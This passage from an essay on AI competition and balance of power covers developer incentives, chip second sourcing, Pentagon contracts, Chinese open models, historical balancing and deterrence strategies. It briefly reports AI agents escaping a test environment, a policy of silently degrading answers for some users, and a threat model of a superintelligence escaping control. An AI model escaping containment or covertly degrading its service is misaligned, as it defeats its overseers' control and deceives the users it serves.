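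Competition probably does more for safety when customers suffer the harm themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that buy access to an AI system and use it to serve the public. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice may lose customers to another agency, so competition makes these companies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits. The developer of the AI system may spend too little, because its customers keep some of the benefit. The paper covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes. Customers can't punish a developer after a disaster that kills both them and the developer, and before the disaster a careless developer may simply look faster than its rivals.

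Governments feel race pressure too. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries are giving up safety rules because each fears that another will dominate AI. This fear can therefore weaken the rules that would otherwise make a race among many developers safer.

Having a lead hasn't reliably produced caution either. OpenAI was at or near the front when its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026. It might have contained them better with more time, but its rivals were close behind, so the incident can't show what a developer with a comfortable lead would do.

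The calls to slow down in September 2026 came from companies that were almost level with one another. Besides the chief executives, more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI, as Fudenberg and Koh note. In their model, close rivals would be expected to make such calls if they had come to see the danger as serious but didn't trust each other to act on it. The calls are harder to explain if a close race always outweighs concern for safety. Still, a company gives up little by asking for a rule, and Anthropic's share-sale filing suggested that the company would not slow down alone.

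On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In his model, if every laboratory had to raise the share of computing it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would use some of the extra safety to race faster, raising the share they devote to capability research from half to three quarters. With the same share for safety and a common limit on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

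## Ways of supporting the weaker actor, and how much is enough

A weaker developer needs enough support to restrain the leader, but too much creates a close race that makes both of them hurry. Supporters therefore have to consider how much support to give as well as who gets it, and they can adjust some kinds of support much more easily than others.

| Means | Who pays | What the weaker actor gains | Can the supporter withdraw it? |
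|---|---|---|---|
| Buying its product | The customer, in money or in worse results | Revenue and experience with users | Yes, after the cost of switching |
| Public procurement | Taxpayers | Revenue and a government's approval | Yes, but slowly |
| Investment | Investors | Chips and staff before it has the revenue to pay for them | No, because the developer keeps the money |
| Taking a job there | The employee, if the leader pays better | Skill and know-how | Partly |
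| Releasing open weights | The developer that trained the model | A model that it can study and build on | No |
| Adopting its open weights | The adopter, who pays for computing | Users and reputation, but often no revenue | Yes, after the cost of switching |
| Rules that force technology to spread | Mostly the leader | Access to customers, methods or staff | Only for technology that hasn't spread yet |

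An investor who loses faith in a developer can sell their shares, but the new owner may want the developer to take more risks. Employees can resign, but the developer keeps what they taught their colleagues. An engineer who moves from the leader to a rival narrows the gap in two ways, by weakening the leader and strengthening the rival.

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) lists procurement, research funding and infrastructure among the ways to spend public money on competition. Konwinski wants governments and philanthropists to pay for a research commons, where scientists could do frontier research without joining a private laboratory. He admits that it wouldn't match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that a smaller budget would push its researchers towards methods those laboratories overlook. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*,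 propose similar institutions and concede that open models weaker than the leaders' would leave power concentrated. A commons might therefore restrain the leaders mainly by training people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that sell them.

### Forcing technology to spread

A government can help all the followers at once by making the leader share. In his essay on the balance of power, Buterin calls on governments to "mandate more diffusion". His examples include the European rule that gave phones a common charging port, and bans on the non-compete clauses that stop employees from taking their skills to a rival. He suggests a tax on proprietary products that would fall to zero for companies that share their technology. He also describes adversarial interoperability, in which developers build products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission,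 such as an alternative app for a social network.

In AI, a common interface could let customers move their software and stored data from one model to another. That would make it easier to leave the leader, but it wouldn't improve the follower's model.

In 1956, to settle an antitrust case, the American telephone monopoly AT&T agreed to license all its patents, more than 7,800, without charge. Corrigan cites research that found a 15% increase in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications, with a significant share of the new patents coming from small and medium-sized companies. The settlement also helped to start the American semiconductor industry. But it barred AT&T from other industries, so the newcomers there didn't have to compete with it. AT&T also kept its telephone monopoly until the government broke it up in 1984. If a leading AI developer had to publish its methods, new companies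 might likewise flourish without any of them catching up with it, especially if they lacked the chips to use what they learned.

### Why a leader might invite a competitor

In the 1970s, computer makers often refused to design a chip into a machine unless they could buy it from at least two companies. The chip's inventor would then license a competitor to make it, an arrangement known as second sourcing. Economists have offered two explanations for why an inventor might gain from this.

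In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, Farrell and Gallini (1988) explain how an inventor can gain by licensing a competitor when buyers have set-up costs. Suppose that a chip costs $40 to make and is worth $100 to a computer maker, which first has to spend $30 designing a machine around it. At a price of $60, the computer maker would gain $10. But once it has spent the $30, the inventor can raise the price to almost $100, leaving the computer maker with a loss of almost $30. If the computer maker foresees this, it won't design the machine, and the inventor sells nothing. If a licensed competitor will keep the later price at $60, the computer maker goes ahead and the inventor earns $20 on every chip it sells. Farrell and Gallini find that licensing a competitor for this purpose raises the inventor's profits when set-up costs are large. When they are small, the inventor can usually earn as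 much without it.

The other explanation, from Shepard's (1987) *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, concerns buyers who can write a price into a contract but not a level of quality. They expect a lone supplier to skimp. Licensing a second supplier forces the two to compete on quality, which makes the promise of a good product believable and increases demand. The inventor may therefore profit from the licence even if splitting production raises the industry's costs.

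AI customers face both problems. They spend money building their systems around a model, and a contract can specify the price of a million tokens much more easily than how well the model must reason. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. A customer who also used another company's model would have been more likely to notice the worse answers, and could have switched to that model.

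In both economic models, however, the leader chooses its own competitor and does so to make more money. The competitor has to be good enough to reassure customers, but it needn't be able to restrain the leader in any other way.

### IBM, Intel and AMD

Intel supplied the processor for IBM's first personal computer, released in 1981. IBM wanted a second American supplier, and in February 1982 Intel signed a ten-year agreement with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). In the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Sole Source Decision Oral History Panel* (2008), former Intel executives gave different accounts of when IBM pressed for a second supplier. Jack Carsten recalled that IBM wouldn't start production without one, while Dave House thought IBM's purchasing department got involved only after the computer had become a surprise success.

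According to the Supreme Court of California in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994), AMD had to abandon its work with Zilog, which had a competing processor design, to join Intel. Because IBM wanted a second supplier, customers gained two sources of Intel's design, but a rival design lost one of its supporters. Intel hoped that its agreement with AMD would make its design the market standard, which would also secure sales of later chips.

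The agreement let each company earn the right to make the other's products by offering products of its own. An arbitrator later found that in mid-1984 Intel decided to accept nothing more from AMD, so that it could be the only source of its next processor, the 386. Intel hid the decision, partly because it feared that customers would buy less if they knew. AMD continued to believe for about two years that the agreement had a future. House's account was less damning. He said AMD's products were so poor that Intel's engineers wouldn't have used them for free. The arbitrator agreed that Intel had no duty to accept the products, but found that it had broken its duty to negotiate in good faith.

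By then IBM could no longer insist on a second supplier. It was developing its own version of an older Intel chip, and its competitor Compaq was willing to build a computer around the 386. Intel offered to make the 386 in two of its own factories, which it called an internal second source. Carsten acknowledged that suppliers had always wanted "as many paper sources as you could find but no real sources".

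AMD eventually became a real source of 386 chips by developing its own version, which it released in March 1991, more than five years after Intel's. The arbitrator blamed part of the delay on AMD's "inertia". He also gave AMD a permanent, royalty-free licence to any Intel intellectual property in its version, and the court upheld that licence. The agreement meant to support AMD had failed, and it became independent through its own engineering and a legal ruling.

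A supporter of a weaker AI developer can ask what that developer could still build if the leader stopped cooperating. A company that only resells the leader's model would have nothing to sell, however many customers it had.

### Two ways of backing several developers

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Although the contracts had the same maximum value, Claude was still the only model available on the military's classified systems seven months later, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The other three companies' models ran only on unclassified systems.

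The Pentagon's four awards had paid for access to alternative models, but not for enough integration to make them usable where the department most needed them, as it discovered when it fell out with Anthropic. In Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026), Emil Michael explains that the department had been "single-threaded" on one vendor and that he couldn't simply turn on another, because connecting a model to classified networks takes so much work. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) quotes Michael saying that the eight agreements of May 2026 gave the Pentagon several paths, both open-source and proprietary.

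All four companies would have existed without the 2025 awards. Even if OpenAI had received the full $200 million in one year, that would have been about 1.5% of its 2025 revenue. The awards did little to change which developer led. They mainly benefited the Pentagon, which gained suppliers it could turn to later.

Microsoft and Nvidia's November 2025 deal with Anthropic was far larger. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing, at least twice what the two companies agreed to invest, and Anthropic (2025) said it would also contract for up to a gigawatt of additional capacity. That isn't necessarily a bad bargain, since a frontier developer has to buy computing from someone. *Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic AI Pact* (Waters, 2025) also notes that Anthropic could still use several clouds.

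The deal also gave Microsoft a second source of AI models. BTW Media describes how Microsoft had relied heavily on OpenAI and would now offer Claude to its cloud customers and in parts of its Copilot assistants. Anthropic became a stronger rival to OpenAI, but more dependent on Microsoft and Nvidia for chips, computing and customers. Someone who worries that OpenAI will become dominant could welcome the deal, but it should be less welcome to anyone worried about the suppliers of computing, because they gained influence over another developer.

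### Cheap Chinese models

Customers can also strengthen a weaker actor without meaning to. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that Airbnb built its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called "fast and cheap". Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built one of its models on Kimi. Neither company seems to have been trying to restrain OpenAI or Anthropic.

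On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation into such choices. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of its figures. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

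The developers' gains are therefore mostly indirect. More engineers learn to use their models, and leading American developers lose sales they might otherwise have made. The Chinese state pays part of the cost. The House Homeland Security Committee found that leading Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

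The committee sees this as a strategy to create dependence. It points out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. It compares the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which became so common in American networks that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

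A customer who has downloaded a model has some protection, because nobody can switch off the copy. But the copy will fall behind newer models, and a company that needs the next version has to accept the developer's terms. The committee also argues that models are harder to trace than equipment, since companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

The two Republican chairmen who conducted the investigation want the United States to stay ahead, but some of their recommendations would support weaker American developers. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. With both measures, customers might move from Chinese open models to American ones. If the government imposed the ban without providing an alternative,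 many would have to return to the leading developers.

Low prices probably help weaker developers more than appeals to principle do. But customers who choose on price have no reason to switch once the balance is restored, so they would keep using Chinese models even if China took the lead.

### Why supporters give too little or too much

A rival that restrains the leader helps everyone, including people who did nothing to support it. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and supporters tend to leave the cost to others because they benefit either way. Suppose that 1,000 companies would each gain $2 million if a second developer survived, and that keeping it alive would cost $500 million. If each company paid $500,000, together they would gain four times what they spent. But if each contribution raises the developer's chance of survival by only a thousandth, it is worth just $2,000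 to the company that makes it. Each company does better by keeping its $500,000 and hoping that the others pay, so the developer fails.

A few large supporters can avoid this problem. A government that expected to gain $600 million by itself would pay the whole cost, and the thousand companies would let it. This may be why governments, cloud companies and very rich individuals have done so much of the deliberate balancing in AI. Relatedly, Asawa and Gonzalez expect private markets to fund too few open models because the return is uncertain.

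However, large supporters can easily overshoot. If the leader's strength is 100 and the runner-up's is 70, three investors who each add 10 to the runner-up will close the gap. If ten investors each add 10 without consulting one another, the runner-up reaches 170. Delays make this worse, because a data centre that seemed necessary when investors paid for it may open after the gap has closed.

Investors' motives also change as a developer catches up. Early investors may want to restrain the leader, but once the runner-up looks likely to win, others will invest for a share of the gains, which is known as bandwagoning. Their money arrives just when a supporter who wants balance would want to stop.

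### Whether counterweights became contenders

Emails disclosed in Musk's lawsuit and by OpenAI show that OpenAI needed much more money than its founders expected. In November 2015 Musk urged them to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, because the smaller sum would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. By early 2018 he believed that OpenAI could become a counterweight to Google only by joining Tesla, and that even then its chances were small. That December, after leaving the board, he put its chance of being relevant beside Google at 0% unless it changed dramatically, and said it needed billions of dollars a year.

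Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that the expense of frontier research forced laboratories founded to serve the public to take on for-profit entities, and that this created their present conflicts of interest. Musk later founded xAI to compete with OpenAI, which was itself a counterweight to Google.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They wanted to do safety research on the most capable models, and restraining OpenAI was not their main stated aim. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for research before releasing a model to the public in March 2023, after ChatGPT came out. A month later TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it expected the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be too far ahead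 for anyone to catch up. By late 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders.

Critics are therefore right that each counterweight became another contender, but this was largely unavoidable, since a developer that stays well behind can't take the leader's customers or check its models. Google no longer looks like the only company that could dominate AI, which is what Altman and Musk said they wanted in 2015.

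It is less clear that the world needed OpenAI to achieve this. Google had similar chatbots in its laboratories by 2022 but was slower to release them, and the success of ChatGPT made it hurry. Without OpenAI, Google might have dominated the field, or it might have developed AI more slowly until someone else caught up, and we can't know which.

The critics' stronger complaint is that people who gave money and labour to OpenAI when it was small and nonprofit had no way to take back their help when its position and promises changed. Many of the people who joined Anthropic as the smaller, more careful laboratory now find themselves at a leading one. A donor can't move a finished model to another company the way Athens could send its army to the other side after Leuctra.

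### A rule for when to stop

Supporters who want balance need to decide in advance when they will stop. To do this, they need a measure of the gap between the developers, a threshold for ending support, and support they can reverse.

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI vary widely. A House report on DeepSeek put it at about three months rather than the often-cited 18, according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. In testimony to the House select committee, Mahmood (2026) cited an Epoch AI estimate of seven months on average since 2023. The House Homeland Security Committee reported in November that Zhipu's newest model matched an American model from five months earlier at building cyberattacks. A supporter who had decided to stop helping the weaker side once the gap narrowed to six months would stop under the three-month estimate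 but continue under the seven-month one.

How to measure whether support is enough depends on what a supporter wants the rival to do. If she wants customers to have an alternative, the gap between the two developers' public models matters most. If she wants to keep the leader from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, she needs to know about its internal models and computing power, which outsiders can rarely see.

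The right amount of support keeps the rival close enough to restrain the leader, but far enough behind that the leader has time for safety work. Suppose the rival's models can protect people against the leader's if they are no more than nine months behind, and the leader needs four months to test a new model. A supporter should then aim to keep the gap between four and nine months. But if the rival's models must be less than three months behind to protect people, no gap meets both conditions. Changing the level of support can't solve that problem, so the developers would need a common rule on testing.

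She also has to stop early if support takes time to work. If T is the smallest acceptable gap, r is how fast the gap is closing, and L is the delay before a change in support takes effect, she should stop when the gap reaches

T + rL.

If T is four months, the gap shrinks by half a month each month, and the delay is six months, she should stop when the gap falls to seven months. Estimates of the gap can easily be wrong by several months, so she should also avoid reversing her decision after every new benchmark.

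Some kinds of support are easier to reverse if the supporter plans for it, though open weights can't be recalled once they are released. Customers can sign one-year contracts, investors can pay in instalments, and governments can lend computing power instead of giving it away. All three can also make continued support depend on the developer's safety work.

Keeping support reversible has a drawback, because a developer that could lose its funding next year has to please whoever provides it. Asawa and Gonzalez want governments, companies and philanthropists to fund their proposed institutions permanently, so that the institutions don't have to turn to investors as OpenAI did. This would make them more independent, but their supporters would then have no way to stop them from going too far. Permanent funding is therefore better suited to institutions that study and check frontier models than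 to developers that might take the lead.

### What one small supporter can change

Even a small customer's choice of AI supplier can matter, because a tiny effect on something enormous can be worth having. A company that spends $50,000 a year on AI would provide less than a millionth of Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026. But suppose that a rival's survival is worth $1 trillion to the world, and that each extra $10 billion in revenue makes it one percentage point more likely. Each dollar of revenue is then worth a dollar to the world. If moving the $50,000 to the rival cost the company $10,000, the world would gain more than the company lost, although almost none of the benefit would go to the company.

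The same reasoning works if the rival needs a certain revenue to survive. Most small purchases would then change nothing, and one would decide the outcome. A customer who has no idea which purchase that will be has the same expected effect as before. But some purchases have no effect even in expectation. If a developer can't get more chips, a new customer may only displace an existing one. A developer backed by a rich parent company or a government may survive whatever its customers do.

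A small supporter matters more when others notice its choice and copy it. In the late 1970s IBM secretly bought memory from Intel, then a little-known supplier, and insisted that the boxes carry IBM's name. One year the purchases exceeded $40 million, and Intel's accountants made Intel disclose them. Carsten told the Computer History Museum that a great many orders followed. IBM was a large customer, but a respected hospital or university could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Skilled people may matter even more, because one experienced engineer can change what a laboratory of 50 people can build.

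Customers who don't want to pick a side can still make sure their software runs on more than one model. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* describes the benefit of being able to turn to a new supplier later as an option value. The current supplier also expects less profit, because it may have to compete for the next contract. Keeping software portable takes a small company some engineering time, and it can help whichever developer is weaker next year.

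## Supporting the weaker side between states

Governments have more reason to support a weaker power that could restrain the strongest than customers have to support a weaker AI company. A customer who dislikes a company's terms can change supplier or sue, whereas no court can enforce a treaty against a stronger country, and a country that loses its independence may never recover it. But governments can also start wars, and support that makes one of them safer may frighten another into attacking.

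### When a shift in power leads to war

In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Before 1914, France lent Russia large sums for railways that could carry Russian troops to the German border more quickly. German generals expected the Russian army to be too strong to defeat by about 1917, and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, thought that if war was coming, it should come soon. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the First World War, but French support for an ally that was catching up gave Germany a motive to fight before the support took full effect.

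Helping a weaker AI power carries the same risk. The help makes that power less afraid of falling hopelessly behind, but it may also convince the leader that a rival is about to overtake it.

Governments have discussed preventive attacks on new weapons programmes more often than they have carried them out. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the idea in 1969, but neither country went ahead. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed enrichment sites in Iran in June 2025, but none of these three countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

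A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* helps to explain the pattern. Suppose a first strike costs I to carry out and has a probability π of destroying the enemy's nuclear arsenal. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. Striking pays only if victory is worth at least

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With I at 1 and D at 100, a strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than about 12 when the chance of success, π, is 90%, 102 when it is 50%, and 910 when it is 10%. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines to keep π low. AI that could locate the submarines or disable the missiles would raise π. The paper assumes that the first country with AGI under its control would dominate the second in every field, leaving it no way to retaliate. On that assumption, a nuclear-armed follower can threaten the leader only until the leader has AGI under its control.

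### How often balancing has worked

Nobody would need to support the weaker side deliberately if the balance of power restored itself, as Waltz thought it did. He wrote that hegemony, in which one state controls the foreign policy of the others, leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". But he and his colleagues had drawn the theory from modern European history, so that history couldn't show that the theory held anywhere else.

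In 2007 the political scientist William Wohlforth and eight colleagues published *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, which drew on eight case studies from outside modern Europe. The companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), explains the method. A state counted as balancing only if it acted to check the power that might dominate the whole system, whether by forming alliances, building up its own strength or copying the stronger state's methods. An alliance against a local rival didn't count. The researchers looked at what states tried to do as well as who won, because a serious attempt at balancing could still fail.

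| System | Potential hegemon | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BCE | Assyria | It dominated the region, then collapsed |
| Greece, fifth century BCE | Persia | It failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Mediterranean, from about 200 BCE | Rome (two studies) | It conquered the whole region |
| India, 600–232 BCE | Magadha, later the Maurya empire | It conquered most of the subcontinent |
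| China, to 221 BCE | Qin | It conquered every rival |
| The Americas, from 1400 | The Aztec and Inca empires | Each dominated its region until the Spanish came |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China | It led a stable hierarchy for centuries |

The Greek victory over Persia is the only clear case of intended victims stopping a potential hegemon, and the sea helped them. Even then, the Greeks' victory monument named just 31 cities out of many hundreds, and Thebes fought on the Persian side. Kaufman and colleagues summarise the overall outcome as hegemony "over and over again". Their eight studies can't show how often balancing fails in general, because they were chosen to test a theory that claims to hold everywhere. Wohlforth's team argued that the choice of cases didn't matter for that test, since even one clear counterexample would refute the theory.

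Balancing failed for several reasons, and most of them have parallels in AI. Some states left balancing to others. Qi, the last Chinese kingdom to fall, had mostly stayed out of the wars in which Qin destroyed the other five. Potential hegemons broke up coalitions by offering one member a separate deal or bribing its officials. Some states misjudged which power was the most dangerous. Around 200 BCE, Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome to protect them from Macedon, which was nearer but weaker, and so helped bring a much stronger power into their region. Others knew they had to copy a rival's reforms but couldn't overcome opposition from people at home who would lose from them.

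According to Wohlforth's team, hegemony became likely when the rising state could govern what it conquered, so that each conquest made it stronger, and no new great power entered from outside. Europe avoided hegemony partly because Russia and the United States joined its contests from the edges. An AI leader might meet both conditions, because captured computing power doesn't rebel as a conquered province might, and no undiscovered region remains from which a new power could enter.

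Followers in AI copy much faster than ancient kingdoms did, within months rather than generations. This matters because imitation has a better record than alliances. *Balancing in Neorealism* (Joseph Parent and Sebastian Rosato, 2015) found almost no firm peacetime coalitions against a leading power in the past 200 years, but found that great powers regularly armed themselves and copied one another's military innovations. Similarly, Japanese warlords in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries resisted each would-be conqueror separately but struggled to combine, and Toyotomi Hideyoshi had subdued them all by 1590. If a balance in AI survives, it will probably be because several states built their own capability rather than pooling it.

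How states react also depends on the kind of power they face. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that European states often formed coalitions against a dominant land power but seldom against the leading sea power. As naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with it. They argue that this was because sea powers mostly wanted access to markets and were less interested in taking other great powers' territory. A country that sells useful AI to the whole world looks like a sea power, even if its systems could one day disable everyone's missiles. Other countries may keep allying with it until they discover that it is more dangerous than a sea power.

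*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009) reviewed four books on the subject, including this one, and concluded that they gave strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics, although a weak version of the theory might be salvageable. Anyone who wants a balance in AI therefore has a reason to work for it, but little basis for expecting enough others to help.

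### The case for a large American lead

Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley would rather not have a balance of power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would be as decisive as nuclear weapons, and that countries with it would completely dominate those without it. He wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead so that it could stop and fix safety problems.

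In *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should restrict its adversaries' access to chips and use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to any country that stopped opposing it. He hoped this could produce an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the position the West held when the Soviet Union collapsed. That November a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

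This position fits the evidence that close rivals push each other to move faster, and it avoids giving powerful technology to a dictatorship. It also assumes that the United States would use a permanent advantage well, and that China and Russia would not try to stop it from gaining one. Promises of restraint could make them less likely to try, but only while they still doubted that the advantage was coming.

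### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals. If it keeps control of the system, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, the system may endanger everyone. They expected rivals to respond by threatening to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on a data centre. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

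Under this theory, a state can restrain the leader without comparable AI if it can observe and damage the leader's AI work. Its allies would then have less reason to help it catch up. Both sides are also meant to make the threat more predictable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and allowing some inspection of those centres.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation examined it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). A later essay by one of them, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. A successful attack might also achieve little. If each attack delays a project by six months, a five-year delay takes ten attacks. If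 each attack has a 5% chance of starting a wider war, the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 40%.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is to see a rival's progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but DeepSeek's cheap training run showed that a better method can matter more than extra hardware. Suppose that 10 of a rival's 200 large projects are dangerous, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. They would raise 28 alarms, only nine of them correct. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects, but if it waited for certainty it might act too late.

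*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that the threats never settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Nuclear deterrence is simpler because both sides recognise a nuclear explosion, whereas nobody has agreed on how much progress in AI should count as a bid for domination.

Another objection, raised in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that deterrence will probably be temporary because chips and algorithms keep improving, which would presumably let smaller and less visible projects become dangerous. The paper also warns that there may always be a risk that someone in a chain of command won't hear that an attack has been called off. But it acknowledges that racing raises the risk of escalation too, and that deterrence could buy time for safety research.

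*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the strategy as a way to manage an impulse towards sabotage that states would have anyway. That is its best defence, because a government that believes a rival is about to dominate it will consider sabotage with or without a theory of deterrence. Measures that make threats clearer would then be worth having even if deterrence proved unreliable. The theory is less convincing as a reason to let one side build a large lead in the belief that the other can always stop it.

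### The argument that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the two main assumptions of those who support an American race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman then argue that these same assumptions make the race a bad idea.

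If superintelligence could cancel a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping that the United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons this might not happen. The country might not understand what superintelligence means, which contradicts the second assumption. The project might be secret, which is implausible at the necessary scale. Or the country might think it could still win the race itself.

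That last exception implies that a close race is less likely to provoke an attack than a runaway lead, which is a reason to help the follower. But developers in a close race also have the least time for safety.

War is the first of three dangers the winner would have to survive. Second, a system able to defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its owner if it escaped control, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. Third, even if the system stayed under control, the few people who commanded it would have unprecedented power over their own country, and American democracy, which the victory was meant to protect, might not survive. If the United States had an 80% chance of getting past each danger, its chance of getting past all three would be about 51%.

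Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are invented to show the difference.

| What happens | Payoff to a state in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to a state in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

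In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the other state does. In the trust dilemma, a state does best if both hold back, and it races only because it fears that the other will. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, then holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p). Holding back is at least as good once p reaches 50%. If racing alone were worth 3.5 instead of 3, p would have to reach 67%. Inspections could give each state the confidence it needs to hold back.

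Katzke and Futerman think that inspection is feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and wouldn't be part of the ordinary economy. That seems less true in late 2026, when companies develop their most capable models in the same kinds of data centres that serve paying customers. They recognise that their argument doesn't apply to people who want the United States to stay generally ahead in technology without expecting a decisive advantage. But it is a serious problem for people who justify a race by saying that the winner will control the world, because they have to explain why the losers would let that happen.

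### American and Chinese dominance compared

China has the second most capable AI industry, so supporting the weaker power would mean helping China. Advocates can point to cases in which helping an unpleasant government protected many other people and did not require approving of that government. During the Second World War, the United States sent Stalin about $11 billion of supplies to fight Hitler. In the early 1970s, Henry Kissinger gave Mao Zedong's government intelligence about the Soviet forces on its border, because Washington wanted China to remain a counterweight to the stronger Soviet Union.

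Eastern Europeans suffered much of the harm from the first decision when the Soviet army stayed in their countries after the war. Critics of helping China argue that a government's conduct at home is the best evidence of what it would do with unlimited power abroad. China has detained perhaps a million or more people, mostly Uyghurs, in Xinjiang. The Communist Party controls the courts, and in 2018 it removed the limit on how long the president can serve. Better AI would also strengthen that government's control over its own citizens immediately, whether or not China ever led the world.

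The United States has elections, a free press and judges who rule against the government, as one did in August over the government's retaliation against Anthropic. A Chinese company could hardly have brought such a case. The evidence that democracies look after their people's long-term welfare better than autocracies do is another reason to favour an American lead in AI.

People who think the difference would be small usually accept all this but question whether it would last. American voters and judges restrain a government that needs soldiers, taxes and public consent. A decisive advantage might free the government from those needs, which is the third danger Katzke and Futerman describe. Foreigners have less protection to lose, because they can't vote in either country, and the United States helped overthrow elected leaders in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. A permanent advantage would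 also pass to future leaders whom nobody can predict.

These arguments narrow the difference without removing it. A country that starts with working courts has some chance of keeping them, whereas one that starts without them would have to create them after its rulers no longer needed to listen to anyone. The identity of the dominant power therefore matters, but how much it should count against balancing depends on what the support would do. Let a be the harm from American dominance and b the harm from Chinese dominance. If support for China lowers the chance of American dominance by x and raises the chance of Chinese dominance by y, it reduces the expected harm from dominance only when

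b/a < x/y.

Suppose that supporting China cuts the chance of American dominance from 20% to 14% and raises the chance of Chinese dominance from 2% to 4%. The support is worthwhile if Chinese dominance would be less than three times as bad as American dominance. If China were nearly level with the United States, the same support might lower one chance and raise the other by equal amounts, and it would be worthwhile only to someone who thought American dominance was worse. A supporter of balance can therefore care a lot about how states behave at home and still want China to remain strong enough to refuse American demands.

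### Export controls on chips

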